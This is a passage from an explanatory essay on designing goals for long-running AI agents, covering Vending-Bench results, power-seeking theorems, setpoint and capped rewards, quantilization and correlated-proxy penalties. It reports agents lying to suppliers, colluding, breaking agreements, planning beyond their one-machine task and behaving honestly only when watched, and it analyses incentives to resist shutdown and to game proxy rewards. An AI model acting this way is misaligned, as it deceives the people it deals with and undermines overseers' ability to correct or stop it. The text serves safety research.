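Vending-Bench can't show whether an agent would stop at the right amount, because more money is always better. Upkeep goals test this directly. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple tasks that ran for many steps, such as keeping a quantity near a target or harvesting a resource without exhausting it. Some tasks had several goals that the agent had to keep in balance.

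The models often did well at first, and some runs went well to the end. In others, an agent suddenly began to increase a quantity it was supposed to keep steady, or to pursue one goal and neglect the rest. It usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the models hadn't simply become confused, because confusion should produce errors in every direction, whereas these errors resembled maximisation.

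The tasks were much simpler than running a business, so the results may not carry over to one. They still matter here because the instruction was sound. An agent that maximises its bank balance is following its instructions, but one that keeps adding to a quantity after it reaches the target is disobeying them. A short test could also miss this problem.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran agents built on six models continuously, with a memory but no assigned task. Over 18 runs, some agents took on long projects, some studied their own thinking and others theorised about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, but there were too few runs per model to tell much about how stable these preferences are. The results show that a model's training can give an agent something to pursue even when its instructions don't.

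### A bad measure or a bad instruction

The lies in Vending-Bench have at least two possible explanations. If the owner wants the largest balance by any means, the balance is the goal, and an agent that lies to increase it is obeying a bad instruction. If the owner wants an honest business that makes money, the balance is a proxy, and the agent is exploiting what the balance leaves out, as Goodhart's law predicts. The agent might send the supplier the same email in both cases, so we can't tell from the email which explanation is right.

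Andon Labs could test whether the instruction or the score caused the misconduct by telling the agent not to make false claims, fix prices or refuse valid refunds, while still ranking it by its final balance. If the misconduct stopped, the original wording would have been the cause. If it continued, the agent would be putting the score above its instructions, and better wording wouldn't be enough.

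Some indirect evidence suggests that wording helps. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. But that test involved coercing a subordinate rather than deceiving a supplier, and the reported effect was a reduction in misconduct, not an end to it.

The experiment should also vary whether anyone monitors the agent. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules", while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons for staying honest. An agent that is honest only because misconduct is risky loses that reason when it believes no one is watching. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs therefore speculates that its limits depend on how easily others could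 detect the misconduct. A ban without monitoring would test this guess.

Obedience can't fully explain the lying, because GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and never lied. The instruction allowed lying but didn't make it necessary. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 also planned to install a second vending machine when its task was to manage one, so it would have exceeded its instructions to earn more.

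These results are harder to interpret because the models were aware that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An honest person can bluff at poker, so an agent that lies to imaginary suppliers might not lie to real ones. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but no one has established that current models can. Both positions are reasonable, and more runs of the same simulation won't show which is right.

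Other tests can also give a different impression of the same model. TechFeed notes that when Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, five days before Andon Labs published the results with 11 broken agreements. Both findings can be true, because an agent that is honest in a standard audit may still lie when it is judged only on a year's profit. Finding out how Opus 5 would treat real suppliers would require comparing its simulated emails with those it sends in a real business under the same instructions.

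## Goals with limits built in

An instruction can forbid particular acts, but an agent with a lot to gain from them has a strong incentive to find a way round the instruction. A designer can instead change the goal so that extreme behaviour earns less reward. The incentive to avoid shutdown is the clearest example of an incentive that such limits have to weaken.

### Why endless goals favour staying on

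Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 at every step after someone switches it off. The courier robot that delivers every parcel has a gain of 0.19, so if it maximises average reward, it does better by staying on. A one-off loss doesn't affect the average, so the robot could give up 1,000 units of reward to block the off switch and still do better. Discounting limits this incentive. At γ = 0.99, a robot waiting for an order would give up at most about 18 units to stay on.

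Subtracting a constant from every operating reward can make shutdown better than staying on, because the reward after shutdown stays at 0. If the designer subtracts 0.5, the robot's gain falls to −0.31 and its best plan is to switch itself off at once. The two options have equal gains only if the constant exactly equals the best achievable gain, which the designer rarely knows. Even then, a robot holding a parcel would do better to deliver it first, since the next two steps earn 18.63 more than shutdown. If it later found a quicker route, staying on would again be the better option.

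### Keeping more outcomes open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reach a related conclusion in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* without assuming that shutdown earns 0. They consider an agent that maximises average reward in a known environment with finitely many states. Only the states where the agent ends up in the long run affect that average.

Suppose a robot can end up switched off or parked forever at one of three stations. We can assign four different rewards to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the robot does best to avoid it. In general, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments of rewards favour the larger set. The proof is that whenever an assignment favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the larger set.

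By the same counting, most rewards don't make the robot stay at station 1 forever. It can pass through station 1 on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown completely.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3 when the agent doesn't discount. Acting optimally doesn't always mean seeking power, and they give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most rewards.

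Turner and colleagues acknowledge the objections that designers don't pick rewards at random and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They reply that the field is trying to bring trained agents closer to optimal, and that a reward without bad incentives may be hard to specify. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the analysis to other decision rules, including quantilization (described below).

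The reply about optimality is stronger than the one about random rewards. Counting reward assignments doesn't show which one a designer would choose, and a designer could pick one of the 6 that favour shutdown. But a designer who rewards a robot for useful work and gives it nothing after shutdown has already chosen an assignment that favours staying on.

### Setpoints and caps

A setpoint reward depends on how close a quantity x is to a target x\*, for example

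r = 1 if |x − x\*| is at most 0.5, and r = 0 otherwise

A thermostat with this reward and a target of 20 °C has no incentive to heat the room to 40 °C, because its gain is the share of time the room is within half a degree of the target.

However, the agent can still increase its average reward by making success more certain. Suppose the room is in range 99.9% of the time. A backup heater raises this to 99.99%, and a second raises it to 99.999%. If the only cost of each heater is its purchase price, an agent that maximises average reward keeps buying them. It also has a reason to guard its off switch, since shutdown would cut its average reward from 0.999 to 0.

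Each extra heater improves the result by much less than the one before, so a small running cost can stop the agent from buying more. If each heater costs 0.0005 per step to run, the first is worth having because it adds 0.0009, but the second isn't because it adds only 0.00009. A reward for unlimited growth may have no such stopping point. A running cost also doesn't deter the agent from a single act, such as disabling the off switch, unless that act has lasting costs too.

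The exact formula also matters. If the reward is −|x − x\*|, a perfect thermostat earns 0 and every real one earns slightly less, so an agent that gets 0 after shutdown would prefer to be off. This formula describes the same target as the previous one, but it gives the agent a reason to press the off switch rather than protect it.

A saturating reward stops growing, or grows ever more slowly, as the rewarded quantity increases. The simplest version is r = min(x, m), where x is the quantity and m is the cap. A courier robot whose reward is capped at 10 parcels a day has no reason to deliver an eleventh, but it can earn more reward the next day, so it still has a reason to keep running forever. A lifetime cap of 10,000 parcels would remove that reason, but the robot would then have no reason to deliver parcels after the 10,000th.

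Caps also discourage long shots. Suppose the robot can deliver 10 parcels for certain or take a 1% chance of delivering 5,000. Without a cap, the gamble has an expected value of 50 parcels. With the daily cap of 10, it is worth 0.1, so the robot chooses the certain 10.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes giving AI systems diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra unit of a resource is worth less to them than the one before. It argues that such systems could be about as useful as risk-neutral ones, and that small payments could keep them from rebelling. The payments would work only if rebelling were riskier than accepting them. If taking control were the surest way to get paid, risk aversion would favour taking control.

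A setpoint written in words may not work at all. In BioBlue, agents kept increasing a quantity they were supposed to hold steady.

### Limits on average cost

A designer can also leave the reward alone and limit its side effects. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The agent maximises its gain subject to

limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d

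where d is the highest average cost the designer accepts. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, gives the general form, which allows several costs with separate limits.

For example, the courier firm from earlier could use method A (10 deliveries and 1 damaged parcel an hour), method B (14 and 3) or a mixture. With its limit of 2 damaged parcels an hour, the best plan is to use each method half the time, which gives 12 deliveries an hour.

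A common way to find such a plan is to subtract a penalty λ for each damaged parcel and adjust λ during training. But the agent always uses B when λ is below 2 and always uses A when it is above 2. At exactly 2, both methods score 8, so the agent has no reason to choose the right mixture. This helps explain Agnihotri's observation that penalty methods often oscillate or exceed the limit. His alternative, ACPO, restricts how far each update can change the policy and uses a bound on how much the average reward and cost can change as a result. He reports that it outperforms earlier methods.

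The cost is also a measured proxy, and a better algorithm doesn't change that. If the firm measures damage by counting customers' complaints, the agent can lower the count by discouraging complaints. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about dishonesty, noting that the learning algorithm can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constrained methods only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

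A separate limit on damage still helps somewhat. The firm can set the limit at 2 damaged parcels an hour without deciding how many deliveries a damaged parcel is worth. Damage may also be easier to measure than everything that makes a courier service good. But the designer has to think of each kind of harm in advance, and the agent can do unlimited harm of any kind that the designer leaves out.

An average also ignores anything that happens only finitely often. *Reward Function Design* distinguishes wanting people to stay in control throughout from wanting them to have control in the end. The second goal would allow an agent to take control now and return it later. If the penalty is 1 for each step without human control, an agent could take control for 10,000 years, then give it back, and still have an average penalty of 0. To forbid this, the designer needs a "never" requirement instead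 of a limit on the average.

### Accepting what is good enough

A satisficer accepts any policy whose gain reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.15, the courier robot can stop searching once it finds a policy that averages 0.15 per step, even though 0.19 is possible.

The threshold doesn't exclude extreme policies. If the robot could earn 5 per step by blocking its off switch and forcing people to order parcels, that policy would pass too. The robot's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the policies that pass, which the threshold doesn't determine. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) describes the related objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since this can be a very effective way to reach the threshold.

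In an endless task, a threshold on the gain also allows unlimited delay. A robot that does nothing for a million steps and then starts work has the same gain as one that starts at once. A threshold for each day's deliveries would prevent the delay, but extreme policies could still meet it.

A designer could reply that the robot should consider ordinary policies first and accept the first one that passes, but this requires some measure of how ordinary a policy is.

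### Choosing at random from the top share

Jessica Taylor's quantilization provides such a measure. It starts with a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the plans that experienced warehouse managers propose, weighted by how often they propose them. A q-quantilizer ranks the plans by expected reward, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and picks a plan from that share at random in proportion to D. At q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%, and at q = 1 it imitates the managers. As q approaches 0, it picks the best plan that any of them might propose.

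The safety guarantee takes only two steps to prove. Keeping a share q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing plan a. If we multiply both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative and add up over all plans, we get

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits a fault in the score and burns down the warehouse. A maximiser is certain to pick that plan, while a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. MIRI reports that Taylor also found quantilization to be the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. The guarantee also covers building a maximiser, because a q-quantilizer chooses to build one at most 1/q times as often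 as the managers would.

As q shrinks, the benefit grows more slowly than the risk. If the plans' scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.67. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the average score by 0.92 standard deviations but multiplies the bound on harm by ten.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal may be false. Suppose a robot can settle at any of 100 stations, whose displayed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One display may be wrong, in which case that station's true reward is 0. A maximiser goes to the station with the highest display and may receive no true reward forever. If the robot instead picks at random among the ten stations that display at least 0.9, at least nine of those displays are accurate, so its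 expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. According to the paper, the guarantee can be much weaker when the agent has to keep moving and can spend little of its time in high-reward states.

The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If ordinary plans already have a 2% chance of disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer may have a 20% chance. The guarantee also assumes, as *when to use quantilization* explains, that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. If ordinary plans have benefits that the score leaves out, such as a manager's habit of checking on new staff, the high-scoring plans may lack them.

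In practice, D is often a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines a related method, which penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. If the training data doesn't show people refusing to do something, the predictor can't rule out that they would do it. Suppose the managers would never disable a fire alarm, but the predictor gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could then do it one time in ten. There is also no established way to train a quantilizer, which one of the researchers behind the risk-aversion proposal calls an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's site.

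### Quantilizing over many steps

An agent in an endless task doesn't choose a single plan and stop. If it quantilizes each action separately, the factor of 1/q applies at every step, and over T steps the bound grows to

(1/q)ᵀ

At q = 0.1, the bound allows a factor of ten billion over ten steps, and a quantilizer can reach it. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the managers take each with a probability of 10%. They complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts, even though each action looks fairly ordinary by itself. If each of these actions ranks highest when it comes up, the quantilizer takes every one of them and the disaster is certain. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

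The agent can avoid this by quantilizing the whole sequence at once, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the sequence is. But this greatly limits how selective it can be at each step. If it is equally selective at every step, it has to choose from the top 79% each time to keep the total factor at 10 over ten steps (0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79). Over 1,000 steps, it has to choose from the top 99.8%, which is almost the same as imitating the managers, and over an endless run it can't improve on them at all this way.

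The agent can do better by choosing a policy once and following it forever. Suppose D is a distribution over managers' complete policies, and the agent picks one from the top 10%. Its expected average cost per step is then at most ten times the managers', and it benefits from the better policy at every step. If the managers' warehouses average one fire every 1,000 years, the agent's expected rate is at most one every 100 years. But the agent can't combine the best parts of different policies unless some manager already does.

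*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* generalises quantilization to tasks with finitely many states. With ordinary discounting, the resulting policy depends only on the current state, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task. The difficult part is choosing the trusted distribution and deciding how far to depart from it.

### Staying near a trusted policy's frequencies

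*Correlated Proxies* takes a similar approach but limits how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. It assumes that a designer chooses a proxy because it works for some familiar pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two can differ by any amount elsewhere.

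The packing robot from earlier can illustrate this. If its base policy packs carefully, packs hastily and waits equally often, its proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.5. We can measure how far a new policy's frequencies μ are from the base policy's frequencies μ₀ with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

This is 0 if the frequencies are the same and infinite if the new policy does something that the base policy never does. The central theorem is

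true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where both improvements are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The designer can then train the agent to maximise its proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

The packing robot's best policy under this objective is to pack carefully 38% of the time and hastily 62% of the time. The theorem guarantees that its true gain rises by at least 0.25, and it actually rises by 0.43, from 1.33 to 1.76. If the robot always packs hastily, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.39, and the actual loss is 0.33.

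The paper uses discounted frequencies, but the algebra also works for long-run frequencies. Either way, limiting frequencies is different from limiting how much the agent's choice of action changes in each state, because small changes at every step can add up to a very different long-run state. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

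The researchers tested both kinds of limit on simulated tasks where optimising the proxy without restriction fails badly. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards average speed. The trained cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps the motorway moving but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely. In the tomato task, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, with both limits based on χ².

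| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on frequencies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

On the traffic and glucose tasks, limiting frequencies achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. On the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. (The tomato robot even beat the one trained on the true reward, which presumably means that the latter hadn't found the best policy.)

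The researchers also tested a chatbot, for which the two kinds of limit are equivalent because each conversation is a single choice. Its true score was 9.16 with no limit, 16.37 under the base policy, 16.94 with the χ² limit and 16.81 with the usual penalty, which is based on KL divergence. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the agent does something, so doing it 1,000 times as often counts as about 7, compared with about 1,000 under χ².

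These results overstate what a designer could expect, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes this criticism and also reports that the trained agents still visited states that the base policy never reached. The divergence should be infinite in those states, but the algorithm estimates it with a neural network that had too little training to detect them.

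Liu and colleagues therefore trained that network for longer and derived a sharper guarantee. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and maximise the agent's result under the worst of them. If p is the proxy improvement in standard deviations,

true improvement ≥ r p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

For the packing robot, the best policy under this guarantee is 40% careful and 60% hasty packing, which is also where the early-stopping rule ended training. The guaranteed improvement is 0.47, which is exactly what the robot achieves. (The guarantee is exact here because, up to scale, only two rewards in such a small task have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, and the true reward is one of them.)

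Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method on their benchmark tasks, including traffic, pandemic response and blood glucose. However, they left out of the worst-case scores any runs in which the agent visited states that the base policy had never reached, and reported separately how often this happened. The guarantee doesn't cover such states, so the scores exclude the cases where the worst outcome could be arbitrarily bad. The designer still has to guess r.

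If the base policy always lets people switch the agent off, then in principle this approach keeps the agent from ever resisting shutdown, because any resistance makes the discounted divergence infinite. With long-run frequencies, a single act of resistance has a frequency of 0, so it doesn't affect the divergence. The designer can fix this by including in the state whether the off switch still works. Then, once the agent disables the switch, every later step is in a state that the base policy never visits.

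This protection prevents the agent from discovering a good method that the base policy never uses. The base policy also has to stay relevant. If a warehouse changes its layout after five years, the agent may have to enter states that the original managers never saw.

### Finite terms with a review

A designer can also replace the endless task with a series of finite ones. For example, an agent might run the warehouse for a term of N steps and maximise

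E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N]

People then review the results and decide whether to start another term, possibly with a different reward. Rewards from later terms don't count, so the agent loses nothing if people switch it off at the end of the term. It still has a reason to resist shutdown during the term, but that reason weakens as the end approaches. A robot that receives a reward of 0.19 per step loses about 190 in total reward if it is shut down with 1,000 steps left, and about 2 with 10 steps left.

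The learning algorithm also has to treat the end of a term as a real end, not as a training cut-off. If it counted the value of the state where the term stops, it would train the agent to pursue reward in the next term, which the designer is trying to avoid.

Terms also remove the incentive for slow exploits. The loophole described earlier produces a net gain only after 110,000 steps, so an agent with 10,000-step terms has no reason to start setting it up. The 150-step factory refit is still worthwhile if more than 300 steps remain. But a term has the same effect on a good investment as on a harmful one if both take equally long to produce a net gain.

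The main objection is that the agent neglects whatever comes after the term. Suppose servicing a machine costs 50 and prevents a breakdown 100 steps later that would cost 500. The agent skips any service that falls due in the last 100 steps, because the breakdown would happen in the next term. It therefore skips a tenth of the services if terms last 1,000 steps, and all of them if terms last 100.

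The designer can correct this by adding a final reward that depends on the state the agent leaves behind. In the first machine example, an agent without a final reward skips maintenance on the last step because this earns 2 more. A penalty of 26.67 for leaving the machine broken, equal to the difference in differential value between a working machine and a broken one, makes maintaining better by 2. When the final rewards equal the differential values, maximising reward over the term leads to the same choices as maximising the long-run average.

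However, the final reward then depends on an inspection, which the agent may be able to influence, and on an estimate of what the next term needs. The handover value also brings back some of the incentives that the term removed. If it includes future reward from a loophole, the agent has a reason to create that loophole even though the benefit comes after the term ends. The designer therefore has to decide which later effects to count. Wear on the machinery should probably be included, but the agent's own chance of running the next term should not.
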